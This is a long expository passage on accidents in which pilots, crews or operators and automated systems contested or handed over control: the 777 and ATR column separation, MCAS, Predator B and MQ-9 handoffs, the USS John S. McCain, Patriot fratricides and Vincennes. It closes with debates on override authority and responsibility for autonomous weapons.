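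Both pilots worked the controls for 53 seconds. For 12 of those seconds, the difference in force on the two columns exceeded 23 kilograms and the columns separated. Boeing designed them to separate so that one pilot could still fly if the other's controls jammed. When they are separated, the 777 moves its elevators according to the average of the two columns' positions, so equal and opposite inputs cancel out. The crew recovered and landed safely. FlightGlobal reported that neither pilot had known the controls could separate.

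The ATR 72, a smaller airliner, handles the same conflict differently. Once its control columns separate, each moves only the elevator on its own side, and the crew cannot reconnect them in flight. Near Sydney in 2014, an ATR 72 was gaining speed dangerously, and the captain took hold of the controls without saying so. The co-pilot, unaware of this, pushed the other way. The opposing inputs overstressed the tail and injured a member of the cabin crew. In French Polynesia in 2022, two ATR pilots kept making inputs at the same time after the captain had announced taking control. Such an announcement is the usual safeguard, but the other pilot must hear it and release the controls at the busiest moment of the flight.

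Airbus sidesticks move independently, so Airbus gives crews a light and a voice warning when both pilots make inputs. Aircraft with linked columns generally have no such warning, because each pilot is expected to feel the other's input. On flight 011, which had linked columns, both pilots still kept making inputs for almost a minute.

### When the automation has bad data

On the Boeing 737 MAX, another civil aircraft, automation worked against the pilots while they were flying by hand. Boeing had added a system called MCAS, which tilted the stabilizer to lower the nose if a single sensor showed the wing at too steep an angle to the air. On Lion Air flight 610 in 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in 2019, that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

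The pilots could stop MCAS from trimming the nose down by pressing their own trim switches, but it could start again five seconds after they let go. Pulling back on the column normally stopped automatic nose-down trim, but it did not stop MCAS. Boeing had not described the system in the pilots' manual. The Lion Air captain trimmed the nose back up more than twenty times before handing over to the first officer. The Ethiopian crew knew about MCAS and switched off the electric trim, but could not turn the manual trim wheel against the air loads. After the crashes, Boeing made MCAS compare two sensors and act only once per event, and limited its effect so that a pilot could always counter it with the column.

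In 2008, a B-2 bomber crashed on take-off from Guam after moisture distorted the readings from its air-pressure sensors. The U.S. Air Force's investigation found that the flight computers had miscalculated the airspeed, wrongly calculated a negative angle of attack, and pitched the aircraft up about 30 degrees. Both pilots ejected as it stalled.

A human override can also be the mistake. In June 2018 a British Army Watchkeeper drone was landing in Wales when its software aborted the landing and put it into a climb. An operator whose view of the drone's position was out of date thought it had run onto the grass. The operator cut the engine, which the drone needed for the climb, and it crashed.

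The evidence does not yet support treating the U.S. Army's loss of an MH-60M Black Hawk on 17 September 2025 as another case. The helicopter was flying between Joint Base Lewis-McChord and Ocean Shores Airport in Washington State when it snagged transmission lines, and four soldiers died. *Failing autopilot and time pressure*, by KIRO 7 News (2026), draws on an Army report obtained in October 2025. According to this account, a pilot had earlier reported "several concerning system malfunctions", including an autopilot that flew lower than the pilots wanted. It is unclear when that happened. The report also describes a proposal to deliberately put the crew behind schedule on one leg so that it could practise making up time.

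An earlier complaint about a fault does not establish that the fault caused the accident. The fault may no longer have been present, or the autopilot may not have been controlling altitude when the helicopter reached the wires.

### Taking control late and giving it back

By contrast, the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System takes control from the pilot on purpose. The U.S. Air Force began fielding it in 2014. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map and continually calculates an escape manoeuvre, rolling upright and pulling up at about 5 g. It acts only when waiting longer would make the escape fail.

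The system acts late so that it doesn't interfere with a pilot who is flying low on purpose. Its designers gave first priority to doing no harm, second to not impeding the mission, and third to preventing collisions. Two arrowheads on the pilot's head-up display move towards each other before the automatic manoeuvre begins. The pilot can override the manoeuvre, and the system returns control once the aircraft is clear of the ground.

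In 2016 the Air Force released a recording of a flight over Arizona in which a student pilot passed out during a hard turn. The aircraft dived, and the student did not respond to the instructor's repeated calls to recover, but an automatic collision-avoidance system pulled the aircraft out. By the early 2020s, the Air Force and the manufacturer credited the system with saving more than ten pilots. Some of them might have recovered unaided, but the count is more persuasive than most claims about prevented accidents because the system acts only when a collision is seconds away.

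The F-16 system returns control to the pilot with the aircraft upright and climbing, whereas the Nagoya crew got back an aircraft that was about to stall. The F-16 system is also easier to design than a general arbiter between pilot and autopilot, because pilots almost never want to hit the ground. A general arbiter would have to settle disputes such as whether to land or go around, in which either the pilot or the autopilot could be right.

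### Rules on override and disengagement

The US certification rule for autopilots on large civil aircraft, 14 CFR 25.1329, now covers much of what went wrong in these accidents. Since its 2006 revision, it has required that an autopilot create no potential hazard when the crew applies an override force. Under the regulator's guidance, an autopilot need not disconnect whenever a pilot pushes against it, but its automatic trim should not run against the pilot and leave the aircraft in a dangerous state when the force stops. An autopilot that behaved like the one at Nagoya would not meet this guidance.

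After the autopilot disengages, each pilot must get a visible and audible warning that differs from every other warning in the cockpit. The system must also show its current mode, any armed modes and any changes between them, and the position of a switch does not count as showing the mode. A simple reading of the warning rule may not cover Flight 593, where only the roll function disconnected, because a designer could argue that the autopilot as a whole was still engaged. The crew would be sure of a warning only if the designer treated the loss of one function as a disengagement.

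The rule also limits transients, the sudden movements an aircraft makes when control changes. Under normal conditions, disengagement may cause no more than a minor transient, which the crew can handle easily. In rare or abnormal conditions, it may cause a significant one, provided that recovery does not take exceptional skill or strength. These limits apply to the first seconds after a transfer. At Nagoya, the aircraft barely moved when the first officer disconnected the autopilot, and serious trouble began eight seconds later.

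US military standards put more weight on how the aircraft flies. MIL-F-8785C, the 1980 flying-qualities specification, required that engaging or disengaging part of the flight control system never produce dangerous flying qualities. For at least two seconds after the transfer, it limited acceleration and roll with the pilot's hands off the controls. It also limited the change in force that a pilot would need to keep the aircraft steady. Its successor, MIL-STD-1797, leaves many values for each programme to set. A buyer can therefore set different limits for a fighter and a tanker, but the protection depends on what the buyer writes into the contract.

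None of these provisions would have covered every case. MCAS was not part of the autopilot, so a rule about overriding the autopilot did not directly apply to it, even though the pilots were manually opposing an automatic system.

### Who should have the last word

The best argument for pilot authority is that automation can be wrong in ways it cannot detect. MCAS and the B-2's computers did what their designers intended with the data they had. A pilot can look out of the window, compare instruments, or remember that a sensor was faulty on the previous flight. In 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 twice pitched down in cruise because its computers had used false sensor data, and the aircraft did not respond at first when the captain pulled back on the sidestick. Supporters of pilot authority also argue that it is unfair to hold captains responsible for aircraft they cannot command.

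The best argument for giving the automation final authority is that a pilot may be unconscious or, if distracted, may react too late. The Russian Ministry of Transport cites studies in which pilots needed at least three seconds to readjust to their instruments after a brief distraction, and 10 to 11 seconds after a long one. On flight 593, the bank grew from 20 to 63 degrees in 18 seconds. A limit that no pilot could exceed might have saved the aircraft. Modern fly-by-wire Airbuses have such limits in normal operation, while the Boeing 777 lets a pilot exceed its limits by applying more force.

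Advocates of pilot authority and of machine authority can both cite accidents, but the accidents support a narrower rule than either side usually defends. A machine should be able to act against the pilot's input, or without any, when the danger is unmistakable and a person could not react in time. It should use cross-checked data, limit its intervention, and leave the pilot a way to stop it. The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system comes close to this, although the pilot can still override it and it acts only if the pilot does nothing.

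Formal authority also mattered less in the accidents than the dispute suggests. The Nagoya pilots and the crew of flight 593 had a disconnect button, and the 737 MAX had switches to cut off the electric trim. But the pilots often did not know which function was working against them or what state it would leave the aircraft in.

### What investigators can establish

Flight recorders capture what an aircraft did much better than what its crew meant to do. At Nagoya, the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission could determine to the second when the autopilots were engaged, but not who had engaged them or whether the other pilot knew. The recorder on flight 593 logged aileron positions but not the force on each control wheel, so investigators needed simulations to work out that two people had been holding the controls. Simulations can show that an explanation fits the data, but another explanation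 might fit too.

Accident reports also give little information about how often these conflicts occur. After flight 011, Air France searched five years of data from its Boeing 777s and 787s and found no other case of separated controls. But in 2022, brief simultaneous inputs occurred on 0.4 of every 1,000 flights by its 777s, compared with a reported 0.44 on its Airbus fleet. The BEA notes that Airbus pilots report these inputs far more often because the warning prompts them to. Crews without such a warning may not know that they have anything to report.

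Investigators also differ in how far back they trace a cause. The NTSB named the Eastern crew's failure to watch its instruments as the probable cause, whereas the Nagoya investigators included the design of the go lever among the causes. A count of accidents due to "pilot error" would therefore partly reflect how far back each agency traced the causes.

The public often sees only part of the record of a military accident. US forces keep much of a safety investigation confidential so that witnesses will speak freely, and hold separate inquiries for legal purposes. The Redstone Rocket's *Investigation report released on fatal helicopter crash*, about another Black Hawk accident, relies on what its editor calls the "releasable portions" of the Army's report. The report on the 2025 crash also has redactions, including the name of the person who proposed the deliberate delay. The shortage of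 published reports of military force fights is therefore weak evidence that they are rare.

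## Accident reports: control passed between consoles and crews

In the accidents above, the people competing for control sat in the same cockpit. When control moves to another console or crew, the new station has its own settings, such as a lever position or a stored altitude. In the three accidents below, those settings differed from the ones in use, and the people at the controls misread what the vehicle did next. Two of the accidents were military, and the third involved a civil agency's Predator B, the type the U.S. Air Force flies as the MQ-9 Reaper.

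### Nogales: fuel valve and camera iris on one lever

On 25 April 2006, a contractor's pilot was flying a Predator B at night for U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) from a ground station at Libby Army Airfield, Arizona. The pilot flew from one of the station's two nearly identical consoles, and a Border Patrol agent worked the camera from the other. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to the head of CBP, describes a "condition lever" on each console whose function depended on which console controlled the aircraft.

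| Lever position | On the console flying the aircraft | On the camera console |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the fuel valve | Opens the camera iris |
| Middle | Closes the fuel valve and stops the engine | Locks the iris |
| Aft | Turns the propeller blades edge-on to the wind | Narrows the iris |

Camera operators usually left the lever in the middle.

The pilot took over at 3:00 a.m. in a routine change of pilots, according to *Human Factors Analysis of Predator B Crash* by Carrigan, Long and colleagues. Soon afterwards the pilot's console locked up. The pilot switched control to the camera console, as the system allowed, but did not consult the lockup checklist, which required moving the camera console's lever forward to match the lever on the pilot's console. The camera console's lever was still in the middle, so switching control closed the fuel valve and the engine stopped.

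The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. The camera console's head-up display was not showing engine data, which camera operators do not use. A lower screen normally listed engine faults, but it mixed them with other warnings without ranking them by urgency, and every fault sounded the same tone. The pilot could not tell whether the second console had locked up too. It had not, and the NTSB concluded that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine after a quick diagnosis.

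Losing the engine also disabled the backups. On battery power, the aircraft shut down its satellite link and transponder to save electricity, and the automatic engine restart could not work without the satellite link. The pilot switched off the ground data terminal, expecting the aircraft to begin its lost-link plan and climb back into radio range. The aircraft began the plan, but without an engine it could only descend, and it soon dropped below the line of sight.

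CBP had approved this pilot to fly the Predator B only with an instructor in the station, but the instructor was in a building across the ramp. The instructor was called by mobile phone, came in, looked at the consoles and said the controls were in the wrong position. It was too late to save the aircraft, which crashed at about 3:50 a.m. within 100 yards of a house. Nobody on the ground was hurt.

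### USS John S. McCain: a loss of steering that had not occurred

On 21 August 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain was entering the crowded Singapore Strait. Its crew could steer from five stations, including two side by side on the bridge called the helm and the lee helm. The captain had come to distrust the ship's touch-screen navigation system. Miller, Rose and colleagues reported for the news organization ProPublica that the system had signalled more than 60 steering faults that month, mostly false alarms. At 4:36 a.m. the captain ordered a switch to backup manual mode, which bypasses the steering computer.

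This change removed a safeguard of the normal computer-assisted mode, in which the sailors at both stations had to press a button before steering could move between them. *Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018), the official investigation by Singapore's Transport Safety Investigation Bureau, explains that in backup manual mode any other station could take the steering without the helmsman's consent. The designers allowed this so that sailors elsewhere in the ship could steer if an attack destroyed the bridge. In the terms of Mercier and colleagues, every station had pre-emptability but no control guarantee.

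The times below come from the U.S. Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports*. At about 5:19 the captain noticed the helmsman struggling to steer and control the speed at the same time, and ordered a sailor at the lee helm to take over the speed while the helmsman kept steering. The crew had not planned this change.

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 5:20:39 | Lee helm takes the steering, and the rudder moves to the centre |
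| 5:20:47 | Lee helm takes control of the port propeller shaft |
| 5:21 | Helmsman reports a loss of steering, with the tanker Alnic MC about 580 yards away |
| 5:22:04 | Lee helm takes control of the starboard shaft |
| 5:22:05 | Captain orders 10 knots, but the lee helmsman slows only the port shaft |
| 5:22:45 | Second-in-command notices that the ship is slowing too little, and the captain orders 5 knots |
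| 5:23:01 | Aft steering, an auxiliary station, takes the steering |
| 5:23:16 | Helm takes the steering back |
| 5:23:24 | Lee helmsman matches the two throttles |
| 5:23:27 | Aft steering takes the steering again |
| 5:23:58 | The ships collide |

The helmsman had been holding between one and four degrees of right rudder against the current. When the rudder centred, the ship began to drift left. The helmsman turned the wheel, got no response and called out a loss of steering. The steering worked, but neither sailor realized that the lee helm station was controlling it. Each sailor's screen showed which station was in control, in a small box of green text only slightly larger than 12-point type.

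The transfer of speed control caused a separate problem. Normally the two throttles were "ganged", so moving one moved both. According to the Transport Safety Investigation Bureau, the transfer uncoupled them, and the sailor at the receiving station had to couple them again by hand. The lee helmsman remembered ticking the box to do so, but Miller and colleagues report that analyses by the Navy and the NTSB found the shafts still acting separately. The starboard propeller therefore kept driving the ship at about 20 knots for more than a minute after the port one began to slow. Slowing down was a sensible response to lost steering, but it doubled the rate of turn, from about 0.25 to 0.54 degrees a second. The captain remembered seeing the rudder indicator at zero while the ship swung left.

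The false report also set off the emergency procedure for lost steering, which sent sailors to aft steering. Steering control then shifted three times in 26 seconds. (The Navy counts five transfers in all, although its timeline lists four.) At the last transfer, aft steering still had an order in place for 33 degrees of left rudder, apparently from a steering test. The crew then applied right rudder and had almost stopped the turn when the tanker struck. The ship had swung about 50 degrees in less than three minutes. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured.

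Investigators never established which action transferred steering control. One of the NTSB's 27 findings, reprinted by the boating magazine PassageMaker, is that someone at the lee helm probably took control unilaterally and by accident. Three sailors who were at the consoles denied touching anything that could have transferred it. The Navy and the NTSB ruled out a malfunction because the system's logs contained no sign of one, so that conclusion depends on those logs being reliable. Nobody pressed the emergency override button on the bridge console, which the NTSB found would have restored steering and probably prevented the collision.

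### Nevada: a programmed climb mistaken for a fault

The Nevada accident began with an orderly handoff on 7 June 2016, when a launch crew passed an MQ-9 to a crew from the 26th Weapons Squadron for a proficiency flight. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* gives the times of the events in Greenwich Mean Time.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:27:11 | Gaining crew takes control, with the autopilot holding 8,500 feet |
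| 22:28:19 | Crew changes a lost-link heading, and the aircraft starts to climb |
| 22:28:44 | Sensor operator notices the climb at about 8,900 feet, and the pilot selects landing configuration |
| 22:28:53 | Pilot identifies the cause of the climb, then cuts power from 30 to 6 per cent |
| 22:29:05 | Crew lowers the stored minimum altitude to 8,000 feet |
| 22:29:15 | Pilot notices the falling airspeed and raises power to 97 per cent |
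| 22:29:47 | Aircraft hits the ground |

The heading was one of several stored values on a "presets" menu. Changing one sent all of them to the aircraft, including a minimum altitude of 9,000 feet that the crew had not noticed. In altitude hold, the autopilot flew at the higher of the commanded altitude and the minimum, so the aircraft climbed.

The pilot thought the climb was a malfunction and selected landing configuration, a manual mode that switched off altitude hold, airspeed hold and stall protection. The aircraft's nose stayed 9.5 degrees up while engine power fell from 100 per cent to the manual setting of about 30 per cent, and the aircraft began to lose speed.

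Nine seconds later the pilot worked out the real cause. But the pilot had already switched altitude hold off when the crew corrected the minimum altitude, which altitude hold would have used. The crew seems to have kept treating the aircraft as though the autopilot were flying it. The pilot also reduced power further, to keep the aircraft from gaining speed in a descent that had not begun. A yellow stall warning appeared, then a red one with a sound. The pilot later told investigators, "At that moment in time I was prioritizing the [handover] checklist."

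The pilot had 767 hours on the MQ-9 and was a qualified instructor, and the sensor operator had 2,407 hours, so inexperience does not explain this well. The U.S. Air Force listed no departure from the rules. The two crews had discussed the handoff by telephone, but no rule required them to discuss or record preset minimum altitudes. After the handoff, the launch crew could still watch the aircraft through its own link but could no longer control it.

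### What the crews knew and which safeguard was missing

| | Nogales | USS John S. McCain | Nevada |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the people at the controls believed | The second console might have locked up too | The helmsman thought the steering had failed, and the lee helmsman did not know that the lee helm had it | The aircraft was climbing because of a fault |
| What the displays showed | No engine data on the main display, and one tone for every fault | The station in control, in small text, and a centred rudder | The climb and then clear stall warnings, with the minimum altitude on a menu |
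| Missing safeguard | A block on switching with unmatched levers | Consent from both stations | A comparison of stored settings with the aircraft's current commands |

The crews in Nogales and Nevada knew who was flying, but not what commands their own station was sending the aircraft, so asking "who has control?" would have helped only aboard the McCain. At Nogales, the most useful information was missing from the screen where a pilot would look for it. In Nevada, the stall warnings worked, but the pilot missed them while trying to finish the transfer.

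### Bumpless transfer

Control engineers call a transfer "bumpless" if the command reaching the vehicle does not jump when one controller replaces another. If both controllers are automatic, a designer can guarantee this by setting the new one's starting point.

Suppose a ship's autopilot sets the rudder angle *u* by the rule *u* = *Ke* + *I*, where *e* is the heading error, *K* is a fixed number, and *I* is a stored correction that builds up to counter steady forces such as a current. If the ship needs 3 degrees of right rudder to stay on course, all 3 must come from *I*, because *e* is zero when the ship is on course. A second autopilot that took over with *I* at zero would centre the rudder and let the ship drift. To prevent this, the designer starts it with *I* = *u* − *Ke*, where *u* is the rudder angle at the moment of the switch. Here that gives 3 degrees. The McCain's rudder centred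 in much the same way, although sailors were steering by hand.

Levers are harder, because software cannot move a lever that has no motor. The cheapest method is a checklist telling the operator to match the positions, as at Nogales. A designer can also block the transfer until the levers match, or have the vehicle keep its last settings until the operator deliberately moves each new lever to the value in use. Keeping the last settings would have held the Predator B's fuel valve open. It also suits a console lockup better than blocking the transfer, because the operator may need to take control at once and may not be able to read the old settings.

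Matching the active controls was not enough in Nevada, because a mismatched stored value took effect only when the crew changed something else on the same menu. The aircraft flew steadily for 68 seconds after the handoff, so an engineer looking for a jolt in the first few seconds would have judged the transfer smooth. A station could guard against such a mismatch by sending only the value the crew had changed, or by listing every difference from the aircraft's current settings before sending anything.

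### Why handover is hard to count

These reports do not show how often transfers between consoles or crews go wrong. Soon after the Nogales crash, Carrigan and colleagues put the mishap rate of uncrewed aircraft at 30 to 300 times that of general aviation, but that figure covers mishaps of every kind. Calculating a rate for handovers would require knowing how many took place. Without that number, a routine practice could look dangerous only because crews do it on so many flights.

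The Nogales records come closest to providing enough data to calculate how often a change of console shuts down the engine. A logbook recorded nine console lockups in the three months before the crash. The NTSB also knew of one earlier engine shutdown after a change of console, in July 2004, on an Altair, a very similar aircraft operated by the U.S. Coast Guard. Its crew restarted the engine. But the NTSB does not give the number of times crews had switched consoles safely, so no rate can be calculated from the two shutdowns.

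Even the number of handoff accidents is uncertain, because investigators classify accidents by the type of error and not by when it occurred. The Air Force put the Nevada crash in the human-factors category "task misprioritization". An analyst who sorted a database by that label would learn that the pilot was distracted, but not that the distraction was a handoff. To count these accidents properly, someone would have to read the narrative of each accident and note whether control had recently changed hands.

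### Crew error, design and organization

The NTSB listed the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of an instructor as probable causes at Nogales. In Nevada, the Air Force blamed the pilot for putting the checklist ahead of flying the aircraft, missing the stall warnings, and recovering too late. Both judgements fit the facts, but "follow the checklist" and "don't let the checklist distract you" are hard to combine into a rule a busy pilot could use. Both crews depended on a procedure because the equipment would accept a dangerous setting.

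Carrigan and colleagues develop this criticism using HFACS, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System. Analysts start with the unsafe acts closest to the accident and work back through the conditions that encouraged them to supervision and then the organization. For Nogales, the unsafe acts included skipping the checklist and the technician's failure to act as co-pilot. The conditions behind these acts were the design of the lever, the recurring lockups and an engine restart that depended on a link the aircraft shut down when its engine stopped. The pilot had missed 5 of 32 required training events, and an official still in training had approved the flights verbally. No simulator was available for practising emergencies. Carrigan and colleagues argue that more training would not have been enough, because designers should expect operators to make mistakes.

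Carrigan and colleagues make a strong case for a design remedy, and the Coast Guard incident strengthens it, since a crew from another organization had stopped an engine in a similar way two years earlier. Their criticism of the NTSB is less fair. The NTSB listed the lockups, poor maintenance and CBP's weak oversight as factors in the accident, and the first of its 22 recommendations asked CBP to have the aircraft modified so that crews could not accidentally shut down the engine. Carrigan and colleagues also drew their facts from the NTSB's investigation. They mainly show how much a reader would miss by stopping at the statement of probable cause.

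An analyst using HFACS can find organizational failings behind almost any accident, but listing one does not show that correcting it would have changed the outcome. A lockout on unmatched levers would have stopped this sequence of events regardless of the pilot's training. It is much less clear that a better approval process would have done so.

The Navy and the NTSB differed more sharply over the McCain. The Navy attributed the collision to a loss of situation awareness after mistakes with the controls, failure to follow the rules for avoiding collisions, and watchstanders who did not know the steering system well enough. It stressed the captain's responsibility but said that no single person bore all of it. The NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* gives the probable cause as the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which led to insufficient training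 and inadequate procedures, and lists backup manual mode as a contributing factor.

The NTSB also found that the written procedures on the bridge did not describe how to transfer control between stations, and that the touch-screen design had made the crew's errors more likely. It reasoned, as quoted in Riviera's *Touchscreens pinpointed as the cause of the collision*, that an operator can see and feel the position of a mechanical throttle. On a mechanical console, the lee helmsman would have been much more likely to notice that one lever was well behind the other.

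The Navy's emphasis on the crew has some basis. The captain rejected advice from three officers to bring a larger, more specialized team to the bridge earlier, and several of the sailors had come from a ship with a different steering system. But Miller and colleagues found that a chief petty officer responsible for training sailors on the system had received less than an hour of instruction. They also quote a confidential Navy report, according to which the system's "known vulnerabilities" had not been "clearly communicated" to its operators. Nobody on the bridge, including the captain, worked out which console had control of the steering. Carelessness might explain one sailor missing a small green label, but the whole bridge team missed it for more than two minutes, so the display is the likelier problem.

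There is still a good argument for insisting on procedures, because redesigning and refitting a fleet takes years. Until then, a checklist may be a crew's only protection against a known fault, so its contents matter. The McCain's crew had no adequate written steps for transferring control, and the Nevada crews had no instruction to compare presets.

### What changed afterwards

After the Nogales crash, engineers proposed a change that would prevent control from passing between consoles when their levers were in different positions. In October 2007 the NTSB could not confirm whether the change worked, because CBP and the manufacturer had not released the design details. By then, CBP had reviewed its programme and strengthened its policies, training and oversight. The NTSB also asked for warnings ranked by urgency, better emergency training, and a backup pilot, or someone equally able to keep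 the flight safe, on hand for every flight.

The Air Force's published report on the Nevada crash makes no recommendations, so it does not show whether the Air Force later required crews to compare preset altitudes before a handoff, or changed the menu to stop heading edits from also sending a new minimum altitude.

The Navy sent all its destroyers new instructions on using the navigation system without accidentally losing control, and said it had improved training. It also planned to put physical throttles and simpler touch screens on new destroyers and refit 32 existing ones over seven years. Some of the current and former officials who spoke to Miller and colleagues were worried by that pace. Physical throttles should make a mismatch between the shafts easy to see and feel, but they would not stop another station from taking the steering in backup manual mode. Unless the new screens prevented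 that, crews would still depend on the instructions and on noticing which station had control.

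## Weapon engagements in which responsibility was unclear

In 2003 the U.S. Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. In both cases, the decision to fire was split among software, operators and commanders. Official inquiries in two countries examined the shootdowns, so more information than usual is public about what the software did and what the crews could have stopped.

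### Patriot's two modes

In semi-automatic mode, a Patriot system fires only if an operator authorises the engagement; in automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. An operator can also abort a missile in flight. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who has worked with Army air defence systems for more than 35 years, traces the automatic mode's logic in *Patriot Wars* (2017) to Safeguard, a 1970s system built to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly and tracks are harder to identify. Its automatic mode gave crews few points at which they could influence an engagement.

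When the Army first fielded Patriot, its guidance was not to use automatic mode. But ballistic missile engagements are too fast and complex for a person to direct each step, and crews switched to automatic against Iraqi Scuds in 1991. According to Hawley, this success made the Army complacent. It then cut training and staffed Patriot with less experienced crews.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that by 2003 Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach would suit a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days of war Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had misclassified one sortie in 10,000, about four friendly aircraft would have appeared as threats alongside the nine real missiles. In fact,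 two of Patriot's eleven engagements were against friendly aircraft. The board judged Patriot a substantial success against missiles, with eight successful engagements and a ninth probable one.

### The Tornado: about a minute to decide

Late on 22 March 2003, a Patriot missile crew shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado as it descended towards its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radar transmissions, and the crew's screen showed it heading straight for the battery. The crew sent an electronic identification query, got no reply and launched.

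The crew had about one minute to decide. The RAF's board of inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if the aircraft had been a real anti-radiation missile, waiting could have allowed it to destroy the radar and kill the crew.

They also had little evidence with which to overrule the software. The Tornado's encrypted transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not indicate. All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it reached battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. (The Ministry of Defence calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery worked without its own link to headquarters.)

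Accounts of the launch differ in emphasis. The Ministry of Defence describes a crew that decided to fire, whereas Hawley blames both shootdowns on the Army's reliance on automatic mode, in which a crew can launch by doing nothing. Someone assigning blame would want to know whether the crew approved the launch or failed to stop it. In either case, the crew relied on the software's classification and a missing reply.

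Other people's decisions had limited the Patriot crew's choice long before the engagement. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, although the RAF board thought they should have reflected the known Iraqi threat. Planners had published a return route that did not allow for Patriot's firing arcs. The American Forces Press Service (2004) reported that the US investigation concluded the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" within the rules. The investigation found no negligence, and nobody was disciplined.

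### The F/A-18: an order to get ready

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted an additional check before Patriot fired again. Units kept the software in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley explains that the director wanted only to prepare. But the subordinate batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker searched for the nonexistent ballistic missile and found a U.S. Navy F/A-18 instead. The missile destroyed the aircraft and killed the pilot.

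Under the standby arrangement, humans could prevent firing by keeping the launchers in standby instead of vetoing the engagement. This gave commanders the pause they wanted, but it also meant that a routine order to prepare the launchers let the software fire. The director either did not know the batteries' mode or forgot it under pressure. As with the vertical speed wheel on the MD-88, an earlier setting had changed what the next command would do.

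An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the missile after launch. Hawley thinks this was unwarranted and that the board judged the evidence with hindsight. He also doubts that the launch crew knew for certain what it had engaged. While the missile was in the air, the director would have had to realise that the order had started an engagement and that the target was false, and then use the abort command.

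The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without approval from its own controllers. This made it clear who decided, but Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask. The new rule was never tested in this way in 2003 because no more missiles came.

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight of major actions, with new software, displays and training to support it. Extra approval steps help only if the people approving can judge the target. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that Patriot officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had atrophied. Hawley regards an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew as fully automated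 in practice. *Machine Failing* (2024) points to an earlier cause, the way the Pentagon buys systems and develops software. Hawley similarly complains that programmes fix their requirements early and don't test with operators until little money or time remains for a redesign.

### USS Vincennes: a true answer about the wrong aircraft

When a combat system reassigns track numbers, a commander who asks about one aircraft can be given data on another. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 as it climbed out of Bandar Abbas, killing all 290 people aboard. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* explains that the captain asked about the contact as track 4474. By then the ship's combat system had adopted another ship's number for the airliner, 4131, and had reassigned 4474 to a U.S. Navy jet. The captain heard that 4474 was descending at 450 knots,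 which was true of the jet but not of the airliner.

The official inquiry, the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), put more weight on stress and on crew members unconsciously fitting the data to the attack they expected. *The Vicennes incident*, which reanalyses the inquiry's data, treats the swapped numbers as one possible explanation for the reports of a descent. This explanation is plausible but does not rule out the inquiry's, since a crew expecting an attack would have had less reason to question a report that seemed to confirm it.

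### Drones that home on a locked target

Some attack drones are designed to transfer control to software during every strike. A pilot flies the drone by watching video from its camera, then marks a target on the screen. Software stores the marked image, tracks it from frame to frame and steers the drone towards the target. The software takes control of the flight path when it locks onto the target, or at a second command if the designer has separated tracking from attacking. The pilot may keep a veto, but a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour reaches a target 500 metres away in 18 seconds, which leaves little time to use it even when everything works.

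The operator can recall the drone only if its radio link works and its software accepts a command to break the lock. The link is often weakest just before impact, when the drone is low and close to enemy jammers. An ordinary remote aircraft might be programmed to fly home if it loses its link, but a homing drone is programmed to finish the attack, and the operator accepts this by locking the target. If a civilian walks into view after the link fails, nobody can call off the attack.

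Reporting from Ukraine in 2025 shows why forces accept this. In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Kateryna Bondar (2025) estimated that manually flown attack drones succeeded 10 to 20 per cent of the time and drones with autonomous navigation 70 to 80 per cent. These wartime estimates do not come from a controlled comparison. In July 2025 the software company Auterion announced a contract to supply Ukraine by the end of the year with 33,000 guidance kits, which it said could track targets up to a kilometre away.

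Neither the success rate nor the number of kits indicates how often a drone hits a target the operator did not choose. A tracker that loses its target behind smoke might pick up a similar shape when the view clears, and an observer would record a successful strike on a vehicle. Similarly, the Patriot crew had not selected the F/A-18 that their missile hit. To detect such errors, an investigator would need the image at the moment of lock and the last image before impact, but the later image may never have reached the ground.

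### Whether anyone is responsible

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that people can be responsible for a machine only if they have enough control over it. If a machine keeps learning in use, its maker cannot predict its behaviour and its operator may not be able to correct it in time. There may then be nobody who can fairly be held responsible for some harms.

Robert Sparrow (2007) applies a similar argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots*. He argues that it would be unfair to blame the programmer, who may have disclosed the risk, or the commander, who did not choose the target, and that punishing a machine makes no sense. Because he believes a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, he concludes that using such weapons would be wrong.

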